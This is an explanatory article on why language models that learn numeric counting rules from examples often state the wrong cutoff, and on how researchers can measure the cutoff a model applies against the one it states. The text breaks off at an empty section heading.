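# Numeric thresholds and counting rules that language models apply but misstate

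## Numeric rules, and the ways a model can misstate them

A language model can learn a sorting rule from examples. After seeing a few dozen short texts marked "yes" or "no", it will often mark a new text correctly although nobody has told it the rule. When researchers then ask it to state the rule, its answer, called its articulation, can be wrong even when the sorting is right. This mismatch is easy to pin down when the rule contains a number. For example, a model might sort texts by whether they have more than four vowels, switch from "no" to "yes" at about the right count, and then give the limit as six or describe the "yes" texts as having longer words.

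No published study seems to have measured a model's answers at each count for a rule like this and compared them with the number the model states. The direct evidence comes from a handful of counting rules in broader tests of self-explanation. The rest comes from related work on how models count, represent numbers and report on themselves.

### Quantity, cutoff and direction

A numeric rule consists of a quantity q(x) computed from the input x, a cutoff t, and a direction. For "more than four vowels", q(x) is the number of vowels in the text, t is 4, and the direction is upward, so the answer is yes if q(x) > 4 and no otherwise. "Pear tree" has four vowels, so it gets a no, while "banana bread" has five and gets a yes. When the quantity is a count, as it is here, the rule is a counting rule. A limit on average word length or on an applicant's income is a numeric rule but not a counting rule.

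Counts are whole numbers, so "more than four" and "at least five" are equivalent, and a model that states one in place of the other has made no mistake. A grader therefore has to check the whole phrase, not just the numeral, because "more than five" would be a different rule. The quantity being counted also needs a definition. "My tiny pony" has five vowels if y counts as a vowel and two if it doesn't, so the definition determines whether the phrase meets the threshold.

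A model may use a different cutoff from the one in the rule. The used cutoff is the value at which the model answers yes half the time, and researchers can estimate it from the share of yes answers at each count. For a model that follows the vowel rule perfectly, it lies between four and five. The stated cutoff is the limit the model gives when asked for its rule.

### What the model has to work with

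In in-context learning, a model learns a rule from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It can also learn a rule through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) used both methods. One set of tests used prompts with 64 labelled examples, and the other used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on 300 sorting problems. The difference matters when a model is asked to state the rule, because it can work the rule out afresh if the examples are in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the prompt may contain no examples, and then the only trace of the rule is in the weights.

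Vowels pose a separate difficulty because models read text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, rather than as letters. The forum post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* gives the example of "strawberry", which OpenAI's GPT-4o receives as the single token number 101830. That number doesn't show which letters the word contains. To apply the vowel rule, the model must have learned from its training data which letters belong to which token, or rely on something that correlates with vowels, such as length.

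As the model processes the tokens, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers look for a property in them with a probe, a simple predictor trained on activations paired with correct answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear version as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h holds the activations at one layer, W and b are learned in training, and g turns the result into the prediction ŷ. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a probe can predict the input language from the first layer's activations in an English–French translation model. For the vowel rule, the probe would be trained to predict the vowel count.

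A successful probe shows that the count can be recovered from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* states explicitly that this doesn't establish whether the model uses the count to answer yes or no. A model could have an accurate vowel count in its activations and still base its answers on text length.

### Four misstatements

Each sentence in the table below is a plausible but defective articulation of "more than four vowels".

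| Misstatement | Example | Where it departs from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantity, wrong number | "The text has more than six vowels." | Texts with five or six vowels |
| Boundary slip | "The text has at least four vowels." | Texts with exactly four vowels |
| Correlated quantity | "The text uses long words." | Texts where word length and vowel count part ways |
| Qualitative paraphrase | "The text has a lot of vowels." | No definite prediction near the limit |

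A boundary slip is easy to miss because the numeral is correct and only the comparison is wrong. It also lowers accuracy very little. If the true rule is "more than four vowels" and a test set has equal numbers of texts at every count from zero to nine, "at least four" gives the right label for 90% of them, and even "more than six" is right for 80%. Without the texts that have four, five or six vowels, both statements score 100%. A high score for an articulation therefore means little unless we know how many of the test texts were close to the limit.

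A different sort of error is to state a quantity that correlates with the one in the rule. If all the texts have the same number of words, those with longer words will usually have more vowels, so "uses long words" will do well on ordinary texts even when the rule counts vowels. Catching the error takes texts chosen to separate the two quantities, such as "Strength through length", which has long words and only four vowels, and "see a bee", which has short words and five. However, "uses long words" may accurately describe what the model is doing, if the model is in fact relying on word length.

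A qualitative paraphrase is a problem because it omits the number but is still true. The yes texts do have a lot of vowels. Sherburn and colleagues report a real example that falls between categories. The rule was that the input contains the word "bat" at least three times, and their fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote "Repeats the word 'bat' and contains the word 'bat'". This looks like a paraphrase because it omits the three, but read literally, "repeats" means at least twice, so the number is also wrong. Other statements combine errors too. For example, "longer texts", offered for the vowel rule, replaces the vowel count with length and omits the number.

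### Correct about the rule, or correct about the model

Whether an articulation is correct depends on whether it is compared with the rule that produced the labels or with the model's own behaviour.

Suppose the examples were labelled by the rule "more than four vowels", but none had five or six vowels, and the model answers yes only for seven or more. If the model then states its rule as "more than four vowels", it has given the labelling rule correctly, but anyone who relies on that statement will mispredict its answer on every text with five or six vowels. The statement "more than six vowels" would describe the model's answers correctly, even though it isn't the rule that produced the labels.

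Only the second of these statements is faithful in Sherburn and colleagues' sense, which requires an explanation to describe the model's behaviour accurately on a wide range of new inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The distinction between describing the model's behaviour and stating the labelling rule is older. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which the researcher Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for solving the task.

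Some researchers want explanations to be faithful as well as predictive. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Behaviour is a good proxy for numeric rules, because a statement with a quantity, a cutoff and a direction predicts an answer for every possible text. But behavioural tests can't rule out every alternative rule. Sherburn and colleagues note that a model with a perfect score on "contains the word 'lizard'" might be using "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word that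 no test includes.

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports how often a model's stated rules met each of the two standards. The study asked a model to state its rule while it classified objects, and annotators checked a random fifth of the rules written in first-order logic. The stated rule agreed with the model's own classifications 95.5% of the time, but the chance that it fitted the evidence so far was 76.6%. A fair share of the statements therefore matched the model's classifications but not the data. The model produced the rule and classifications in the same exchange, so some of the agreement may come from the model following what it had just written. The task also didn't involve locating a cutoff, so the results apply to numeric rules only by analogy.

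Sherburn and colleagues looked for the same thing by reviewing hundreds of articulations by hand. They were prepared to accept an articulation that differed from the intended rule but described the model's behaviour, and they found no such case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had kept only the rules that each model already applied best, so the model's behaviour could not differ much from the intended rule. A cutoff that is off by one could still pass this filter, since it reduces accuracy so little.

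A model can also give the same answers twice but state different rules. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026), a leading model used past records and a public rule to decide new borderline cases, and got 347 of 360 right. Two calls with identical input gave the same test answers, but the rules the model stated differed on 450 valid cases. If its behaviour was the same in both calls, at least one of the stated rules misdescribes that behaviour on each of those cases.

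A model can fail to apply a threshold even when the prompt states it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models a threshold for answering a question, along with the probability that their answer was correct. When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, the threshold that two of the model families, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, effectively applied rose by only 0.07 to 0.31. The experiment can't isolate the cause, but a model that reported the prompt's threshold as its own would have misstated the one it applied.

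### Why researchers plant the rules

Most of this work relies on artificial rules, such as a word repeated three times, because a short piece of code can compute the correct answer. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), Spangher, Ho and colleagues studied how well one model can recover a concept from another model's labels. Most of their concepts came from real criteria for judging writing, such as "comic voice", but no program can compute whether a text has a comic voice. So they added rules with computable labels to the criteria, such as "this text contains at least one question mark" (a counting rule with the smallest possible cutoff), to find out how much their method could recover at best.

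They also chose not to grade statements mainly by their wording, because labelled examples carry traces of how the original rule was phrased, and a model can pick up words that sound like the rule without being able to apply it. Instead, they mainly applied the recovered statement to new texts and compared the resulting labels. This helps only partly, because a simple rule such as "longer than the median" also carries over to new texts. Success shows that the labels followed some rule that words can express, but possibly not the intended one. Researchers can tell the difference when they have planted the rule themselves.

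Sherburn and colleagues also point out that the difficulty of artificial rules is easy to adjust. This helps researchers find the limit of a model's ability to articulate rules, which they can't do with a task on which every articulation succeeds or every one fails.

The drawback of this approach is its distance from the decisions people care about. Mayne and colleagues instead used real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. To turn the records into prompts, they grouped the numbers into bands, so that a patient is "between 40 and 50 years old". That is sensible for their purpose, but it means the study could not detect where between 40 and 50 a model set an age limit.

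### When someone relies on the number

A lender's model might approve applicants with incomes above €35,000 but, when asked, state the limit as €30,000. An applicant earning €28,000 who relied on that figure could find better-paid work, reapply at €32,000 and be refused again. "Higher incomes do better" would have been a poor explanation, but she would have known to ask how much more she needed to earn.

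European law already addresses this kind of discrepancy. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a dispute over an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, that whoever controls the data must describe the procedure and principles actually applied. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, the court thought it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For a numeric rule, that means telling them how far they were from the cutoff. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must explain a mismatch between the actual profiling result and the one it communicated. The case did not concern a language model's account of itself, but a lender that passed on such an account would be making a claim about its actual procedure.

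Self-explanations can help an observer predict a model's behaviour. Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between an observer's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy, but that 5–15% of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict it. The weaker predictors improved and the stronger ones got worse, because the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, many of them wrong. Neither study tested exact cutoffs.

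A wrong number can be at least as safe as a vague statement. "More than six vowels" still gives the right label for every text with up to four vowels or with seven or more, while "a lot of vowels" leaves the reader to guess where "a lot" begins. A wrong number does harm in the cases between the stated cutoff and the one the model uses. In the lending example, those are the applicants with incomes between €30,000 and €35,000, who have the most reason to ask for the limit and cannot tell from the answer that it is wrong.

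## What labelled examples reveal about a cutoff

A model can state the wrong cutoff because its examples fit more than one. Suppose the rule is "more than four vowels", and a prompt contains three No texts with 1, 2 and 3 vowels and three Yes texts with 6, 7 and 9. "More than three", "more than four" and "more than five" all sort these texts correctly. If the model states "more than five", a grader who knows the rule will mark it wrong, even though it fits all six examples.

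### The cutoffs that fit

Machine-learning researchers use the term "version space" for the set of rules that agree with every example. If the rule is to answer Yes when the count is more than t, only two examples determine this set: the No text with the highest count, L, and the Yes text with the lowest count, U. The rule fits when t is at least L and less than U, which leaves U − L possible cutoffs. Here L is 3 and U is 6, so the cutoff could be 3, 4 or 5. The texts with 1, 2, 7 and 9 vowels don't narrow this range, and fifty more like them wouldn't either.

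To get down to a single cutoff, the prompt needs a No text with exactly four vowels and a Yes text with exactly five. A researcher who picks the examples by hand can manage this with two texts, provided the model already knows that it should count vowels and that more of them means Yes. Random examples take longer. Suppose a text is equally likely to have any number of vowels from 0 to 9. The chance that none of n texts has four vowels is 0.9^n, and the chance that none has five is the same. Adding these two figures counts the cases where both are missing twice, so their probability, 0.8^n, has to come off once:

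P(one cutoff left) = 1 − 2(0.9^n) + 0.8^n

Even a flawless learner can identify the cutoff in only about 66% of prompts with 16 examples and about 93% of prompts with 32.

An even spread of counts is a generous assumption. If only 2% of texts have four vowels and another 2% have five, the probability that n examples include both counts is 1 − 2(0.98^n) + 0.96^n, which is much lower than with an even spread.

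| Number of examples | Chance of one cutoff left, 10% of texts at each count | Chance of one cutoff left, 2% at each count |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 2% |
| 16 | 66% | 7% |
| 32 | 93% | 22% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 52% |

The second situation is easy to create by accident. Sherburn and colleagues used prompts with 32 or 64 examples, each a string of five common words. Five common English words together usually contain more than four vowels, so if someone applied the vowel rule to such strings, very few examples would fall near the limit.

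They had a similar problem with words. If the rule is "contains the word 'dog'", lower-case examples can't show whether "DOG" counts, so they added altered inputs to settle such cases. For a counting rule, the texts just below and just above the limit settle the question.

### What a Bayesian learner would believe

The version space contains every cutoff that fits the labelled examples, but it doesn't rank those cutoffs. A Bayesian learner ranks them by probability. It gives each cutoff a prior probability before seeing the examples, multiplies that by how well the cutoff predicts them, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

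In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum (1999) tested how people generalize number concepts from examples. He told eight people that a computer program accepts some of the numbers under 100, showed them one or four that it accepts, and asked how likely it was to accept others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated powers of two near 1 and other numbers near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, the ratings fell gradually, dropping below one half two or three steps beyond the largest or smallest example.

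His model has 5,083 hypotheses h, which are either mathematical properties, such as "even", or intervals, such as "between 16 and 23". Because the examples X are random draws from the accepted numbers, a hypothesis that contains |h| numbers gives n examples a probability of 1/|h|^n, if it contains them all. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle, and its effect is that small hypotheses gain on large ones with every example. To predict whether a new number y belongs, the model doesn't pick a winner. It adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include y:

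p(y belongs | X) = Σ p(h | X), over every h that contains y

The predictions fitted people's ratings well (R² = 0.91). A variant that used only the smallest consistent hypothesis did far worse (0.47).

The size principle drops out when someone draws texts without regard to their labels and then marks each one Yes or No. Every surviving cutoff predicts all of the labels with certainty and every other cutoff gets at least one wrong, so the data can't favour one survivor over another. Tenenbaum also describes this all-or-nothing version. The learner's belief in a cutoff t is then its prior, rescaled over the cutoffs that fit:

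p(t | data) = p(t) / [p(L) + … + p(U − 1)]

(If a researcher instead draws three texts from each side of the limit, the size principle applies to both sides. With counts spread evenly from 0 to 9 and an even prior, "more than four" drops from 33% to about 31%, so it makes little difference here.)

In the opening example, an even prior gives the cutoffs 3, 4 and 5 a probability of one third each. The learner should then give Yes a probability of 0 for up to three vowels, 1/3 for four, 2/3 for five and 1 for six or more. The cutoff it uses is midway between four and five, which matches the true rule. But if it picks a rule to state in proportion to its beliefs, it will name the wrong number two times out of three. A learner that reasons perfectly and knows its own beliefs can therefore sort correctly and still state the wrong limit. To report its beliefs accurately, it would have to answer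 "more than some number from three to five", which it can't do if the prompt requires a single rule.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a learner whose hypotheses about numbers are English sentences. The prior for each sentence is the probability a language model assigns to it, and the rules the learner outputs are samples from the posterior given the examples. In such a learner, the number in the stated rule depends partly on how often people write similar phrases.

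None of this establishes that an ordinary language model reasons in a Bayesian way. The Bayesian learner is more useful as a measure of how much anyone could know from the examples. Tenenbaum's model is incomplete even for people. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) trained a neural network to imitate it, then tuned the network on people's answers, and the tuned network predicted people better than the original model did. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* found that language models fit human learning of logical rules at least as well as Bayesian models do, but make different predictions about which rules people infer.

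### Favourite numbers

When several cutoffs fit equally well, which one the learner favours depends on its prior. Suppose it starts out thinking a limit of 5 is three times as likely as either 3 or 4, because 5 is a rounder number. After the six examples, it gives limits of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, so it will most often state the rule as "more than five". It also gives a text with five vowels only a 40% chance of being a Yes, so the cutoff it applies has moved above five.

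If the preference for 5 affected only how the learner described its rule, the stated cutoff would shift but the cutoff it used would not, so the learner would be misreporting its rule.

A bias toward round numbers can have more effect when the counts are larger. If the longest text labelled No has 46 words and the shortest labelled Yes has 54, any minimum from 47 to 54 words fits the labels, and 50 is an obvious choice even if the true minimum is 47.

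Models favour round numbers when they give estimates. *One Size Fits None* (2026) tested investment advice and found that, without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages models allocated were multiples of 5. An even spread would produce 20%. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the three most common values made up 78.2–92.1% of the answers. The preference for round numbers persisted on scales with irregular ranges.

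*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people, too, use round numbers when they don't know the exact value, and that listeners usually take these numbers as approximate. A model that has picked up this habit might write "more than 50 words" to mean roughly 50, and a grader who reads this literally would mark it wrong.

A different request can reverse models' preference for round numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked for a random integer and compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that makes them follow requests. Leaving out the ends of the range, the untuned models gave multiples of 10 about as much probability as an even spread would (0.92 to 1.12 times), whereas the tuned models gave them far less (0.00 to 0.12 times). Stating a rule's limit seems closer to estimating than to picking at random, so a preference for round numbers is more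 likely there, but none of these experiments asked models to state such a limit.

When several numbers are equally good answers, a model may still concentrate its answers on one or two. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked models for a number between 1 and 30. Qwen3-4B put 79% of its probability for the candidate numbers on 17, while the larger Qwen3-8B put 53% on 15 and 47% on 17. Likewise, if the labelled examples fit three cutoffs equally well, a model could give the same one every time. Asking it repeatedly would then not reveal that the examples fit other cutoffs too.

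### Quantities that rise together

So far the learner has known that it should count vowels, but usually it has to work that out too. Longer texts tend to have more vowels, letters, words and tokens, so in six ordinary texts a limit on letters may well separate Yes from No as cleanly as a limit on vowels. Both rules then fit the examples, and a learner that finds length the more plausible criterion will answer "longer texts", which is reasonable given such poor examples. More examples of the same kind help only slowly, because the two rules label few of them differently.

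The four texts below separate the quantities for the rule "more than four vowels".

| Text | Vowels | Letters | Words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moon | 4 | 8 | 2 | No |
| Six black cats sat | 4 | 15 | 4 | No |
| I see a cat | 5 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Spring mountains | 5 | 15 | 2 | Yes |

Any limit on the number of letters or words labels exactly two of the four examples correctly, which is no better than guessing. A limit on average word length can get three right but fails on "I see a cat". The examples closest to the vowel limit have four and five vowels, so "more than four" is the only rule of the form "more than n vowels" that fits all four examples.

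The table has no column for tokens because the count depends on the model. If a model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, gives each of these words one token, the token count equals the word count, which the table already covers. Otherwise the researcher has to run the tokeniser and choose words by their token counts. Sherburn and colleagues kept the word count at five in each ordinary input, and in one trial they also used only single-token words, which didn't significantly improve GPT-3's sorting. Using both controls holds the numbers of words and tokens constant, but the numbers of letters and vowels can still rise together.

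A contrived rule can still fit all the labelled examples, as "lizard or zyrpluk" did. For instance, "more than ten letters or more than three words, but not both" also sorts the table perfectly. The only reason to doubt this rule is its low prior probability, and nobody knows in detail what priors a language model has about strings like these.

### Sorting without a cutoff

A model could also sort texts well without using a limit, by copying the label of the closest example. Suppose the examples have 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 vowels. A text with four vowels is closest to the example with three and gets a No, and a text with five is closest to the example with six and gets a Yes. The switch comes between four and five, as it does for the Bayesian learner with an even prior. "More than four vowels" would accurately describe these answers, but the model would have to infer that rule from the examples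 or from its own answers, because it never used a limit.

A gradual response curve isn't enough to identify the method that produced it. Tenenbaum showed that averaging over many overlapping intervals produces the same kind of slope as comparison with stored examples, and he treated rules and similarity as two ends of a continuum. The slope also disappears slowly when the hypotheses overlap heavily. In an earlier paper, Tenenbaum studied concepts defined by intervals along measurable dimensions, which are similar to cutoffs, and the slope took around 50 examples to sharpen into a rule.

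A better test uses a text that closely resembles an example but falls on the other side of the limit. Suppose the prompt labels "I see a cat" as Yes. A model that applies the rule will answer No to "I met a cat", which has only four vowels, while a model that goes by resemblance will answer Yes. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) does this with made-up words. Each prompt defines an ending for each of four features, shows three of the four combinations and asks for the missing one. In the paper's example, a model that applies the definitions answers "wug-or-nak", and one that copies the closest example answers "wug-or-um".

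*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim that models rely on similarity. It tested models on lists of numbers shown before and after a hidden transformation, such as replacing the first two numbers with the sum of the last two. The models had to give either the rule or the result for a new list. With five examples and lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and gave the right result 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%. In most cases models also needed fewer examples to get a result right than to state the rule. When GPT-4o had to write down a rule and then apply it, its accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 56%.

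This gap alone doesn't show whether a model has no rule or has one it can't put into words, so the researchers varied how close the examples were to the new list. With five examples and lists of five numbers, GPT-4o got 84% right when every example differed from the new list by at most one in each position, 66% with randomly chosen examples, and 49% when every example differed by more than one in every position. Close examples clearly helped, but 49% is high for a model that only looks up neighbours. Copying would rarely work even with close examples, because the result for a neighbouring list usually needs adjusting. GPT-4o must have picked up at least part of the transformation.

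The finding also applies poorly to cutoffs. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit of close examples to continuity, meaning that similar inputs in their tasks have similar outputs. A cutoff breaks this continuity at the limit. A text with four vowels is equally close to texts with three and five, which have opposite labels. A model that relies on nearby examples should therefore do well far from the limit but become unreliable near it.

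*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) tested the role of similarity in text classification by giving the same examples to three language models and two simple classifiers. The classifiers were nearest neighbours, which takes a majority vote among the closest examples, and logistic regression, which fits a boundary between classes. The models' answers agreed slightly more often with nearest neighbours. However, the researchers had chosen examples similar to each test text, which suits that method, and the tasks involved labelling things such as news topic and sentiment. On one sentiment dataset with ten examples, the language models scored 90–93% and both classifiers about 72%, probably because the models already knew what positive and negative reviews look like, whereas they would have no such knowledge of a made-up vowel rule.

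Results on Tenenbaum's number task suggest that o1-mini relies little on similarity. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the OpenAI model 255 sets of example numbers and asked about every number from 1 to 100. Its answers showed little of the gradual fall-off seen in people's answers. When they fitted Tenenbaum's model to the answers, the share of the prior on mathematical rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. Of the variants they tried, the one that best fit o1-mini ignores priors and picks the hypothesis that makes the examples most probable. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B showed no systematic pattern based on either rules or similarity.

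o1-mini's share of 1 for mathematical rules leaves a share of 0 for intervals such as "less than 10", which are the kind of concept a cutoff defines. The model appeared to follow rules, but they were rules like "even numbers" or "powers of two", so the result is no evidence that it would learn a cutoff. Choosing the most probable hypothesis would not help it state one either, because all cutoffs that fit the Yes and No labels fit them equally well. The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

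## Measuring the cutoff a model uses and the one it states

A model's accuracy doesn't show where it switches from No to Yes. Suppose the rule is "more than four vowels" and the texts' vowel counts are spread evenly from 0 to 9. A model that starts answering Yes at six vowels instead of five gets 90% of the texts right, and so does a model that switches in the right place but gets a random 10% wrong. A grader who knows only their scores can't tell which model should describe its rule as "more than five vowels" and which as "more than four".

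### The response curve

To get around this, a researcher writes many texts with each number of vowels, has the model label each one in a separate call, and calculates the share of Yes answers at each count. All the texts should have the same number of words and letters, or the share could rise simply because the texts get longer. The reverse experiment, with four vowels in every text and varying lengths, is also useful. A model that goes by the number of vowels will give about the same share of Yes answers at every length.

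The researcher then fits a curve to the shares, for example a logistic one:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − c)/s))

Here q is the number of vowels, c is the cutoff the model uses, and s is the width of the transition. A smaller s makes the curve look more like a step. Suppose the fit gives c = 4.5 and s = 0.5. The table shows how often the model then answers Yes, and how often each of two possible statements of its rule would predict its answer.

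| Vowels | Yes answers | "More than four" predicts the answer | "More than six" predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| 6 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 7 | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Over all counts from 0 to 9, "more than four" predicts 94% of the model's answers and "more than six" predicts about 80%. No limit on vowels could do better than 94%, because the model answers inconsistently near its cutoff. On the scale of the curve, "more than six" puts the cutoff at 6.5, halfway between the last No and the first Yes, which is two counts too high. "At least six" would put it at 5.5. The distance is more informative than the 80%, which makes the stated rule look fairly accurate even though it is wrong for most texts with five vowels and nearly all texts with six.

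If there are 50 texts at each vowel count and the answers are independent, the estimate of c in this example has a standard error of about 0.1, so it would usually fall between 4.3 and 4.7. About 97% of the information about c comes from texts with three to six vowels, so any extra texts should be in that range. This also avoids having to write more long texts without vowels, which is hard.

Texts far from the limit are still useful, because they expose errors that have nothing to do with the count. Psychologists call the response curve a psychometric function, and Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give a general form that allows for such errors:

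ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

F is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic one above. In a yes/no task, γ is the share of Yes answers that remains even at the lowest counts, and λ is the share of No answers that remains even at the highest. Leaving these out can badly distort the fit. In Wichmann and Hill's example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task and makes one careless mistake on the last trial of the easiest block. With λ fixed at zero, that mistake cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. When λ can vary between 0 and 0.06, the fitted slope is 1.062 despite the mistake. Similarly, if a language model misreads the request on a couple of texts with nine vowels, its transition could appear much wider than it is.

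*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to language models that accept images, with ten presentations of each pattern at each contrast and a separate curve for each wording of the question. The threshold was the contrast at which the model answered Yes half the time. Other researchers infer thresholds from when a model bets or abstains. Neither the paper nor this other work compares the measured threshold with the cutoff a model states for a rule it has learned.

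Researchers may have to test a wider range of counts when the limit is larger. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, asked small models questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is the larger quantity. Llama-3-8B needed a relative difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart, which is in the human range, while Mistral-7B did not show a human-like threshold. If counts in texts behave the same way, a model can tell four vowels from five but will struggle to tell 48 words from 52, and a researcher who tests only counts from 45 to 55 will miss most of the transition. However, Cacioli's questions stated the quantities, so the models didn't have to count anything.

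### What the curve leaves open

A shallow curve has at least two explanations. The model may count badly, sometimes mistaking four vowels for five, or it may count well but apply a cutoff that varies between prompts. Suppose a model counts perfectly, and its cutoff depends on the order of the examples in the prompt. The cutoff is 2.5 for 5% of the orders, 3.5 for 22%, 4.5 for 46%, 5.5 for 22% and 6.5 for 5%. If the researcher pools the answers across orders, the shares of Yes at three, four, five and six vowels are 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%, the same as in the table above, even though the cutoff is sharp in every prompt.

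Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions in psychology, explains why. The model answers Yes when its count, q + e, exceeds its cutoff, t + d, where e is the counting error and d is the shift in the cutoff. This is equivalent to e − d > t − q, so for a given q and t the answer depends only on the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent, the variance of that difference is the sum of their variances, and only the sum can be estimated from the curve.

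Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated observers whose sensitivity stayed constant but whose criterion, or cutoff, drifted from trial to trial. The fitted curve got flatter as the drift grew, so assuming a fixed criterion would have made the observers seem less sensitive than they were.

Repeating the same inputs is an obvious next step. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* explains this double-pass method for experiments in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Each person judges every item twice, and the researcher counts how often the two answers agree. But Cabrera, Lu and Dosher (2015), in *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks*, point out that with yes/no answers this measures only the total noise. Their version of the task has five unknowns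 but yields only four measurements. They therefore combine the repetitions with confidence ratings. Three response categories give ten measurements for seven unknowns, and their simulations recovered both decision noise and encoding noise over a range of conditions.

Language models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can run the same texts with the examples in many different orders and fit a separate curve for each order. If the curves are steep but in different places, the cutoff moves with the prompt. If they are all shallow and in about the same place, the order of the examples isn't what makes them shallow. The researcher can then replace each text with its vowel count ("a text with four vowels"), which should make the curve steeper if poor counting was the problem.

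How the software picks the answer also affects the slope. Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 27% on every text with four vowels. If the software draws answers at random according to the model's probabilities, about 27% of these texts get a Yes, but if it always takes the most probable answer, none do. Recording the probabilities themselves is safest.

The position of the curve is ambiguous too. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* notes that a change in either the criterion or the internal response can shift the curve, because behaviour shows only where one lies relative to the other. A model that always misses one vowel and answers Yes when it counts more than three will switch from No to Yes between four and five actual vowels. If it then states its rule as "more than three vowels", it misdescribes its answers by one vowel but correctly reports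 the limit it applied to its own count. To check whether the model is miscounting, the researcher also has to ask it how many vowels the texts have.

### Asking for the cutoff

The stated cutoff depends on how the researcher asks for it. An open question such as "What rule did you use?" is the best way to find out whether the model mentions vowels at all, because the question doesn't suggest them. But if the model replies "texts with a lot of vowels", it may be unable to state a number, or it may have left the number out because the question didn't ask for one.

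Asking for a number ("You answer Yes when a text has more than how many vowels?") gets a specific answer, but a model that can't identify its cutoff will still give a number, quite possibly one that models often give when they estimate. The question also reveals that the rule counts vowels and that higher counts get a Yes. It helps to ask for a probability for each possible cutoff instead. A model whose examples fit three cutoffs equally well could then give each of them one third.

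Multiple-choice questions reveal even more of the answer. With "more than three", "more than four", "more than five" and "more than six" as options, a random choice is right a quarter of the time, and a model may pick the right rule even if it could never have produced it unprompted. The options also have to include the cutoff the model uses. If poor examples taught it to answer Yes only for eight or more vowels, none of these four options would be faithful, and the researcher would not find out.

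A researcher can also test the statement's predictions rather than analyze its wording. They give the statement to a fresh copy of the model, without the examples, and compare the copy's labels with the original model's. This works for any statement, but the copy shares the original's quirks. If both count y as a vowel, a copy applying "more than four vowels" will match the original's answers very well, and a person applying it will match them less well. When the statement contains a number, a few lines of code can apply it literally. Comparing how well the code and the copy match the original shows how much the copy's interpretation contributed.

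*The Quine Test* (2026) has the most useful set of comparisons for this kind of test, although it concerns a model's general self-description of about 500 words. It compares the self-description with a version reworded by another model, a description based on a record of the model's choices, a plain list of such choices, and a baseline with no description. All of these would also suit a test of a stated cutoff. The reworded version would show whether the result depends on a lucky phrase, the description based on past choices would show how good the statement could have been, and the baseline would show what the copy does without help.

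### Statements without a number

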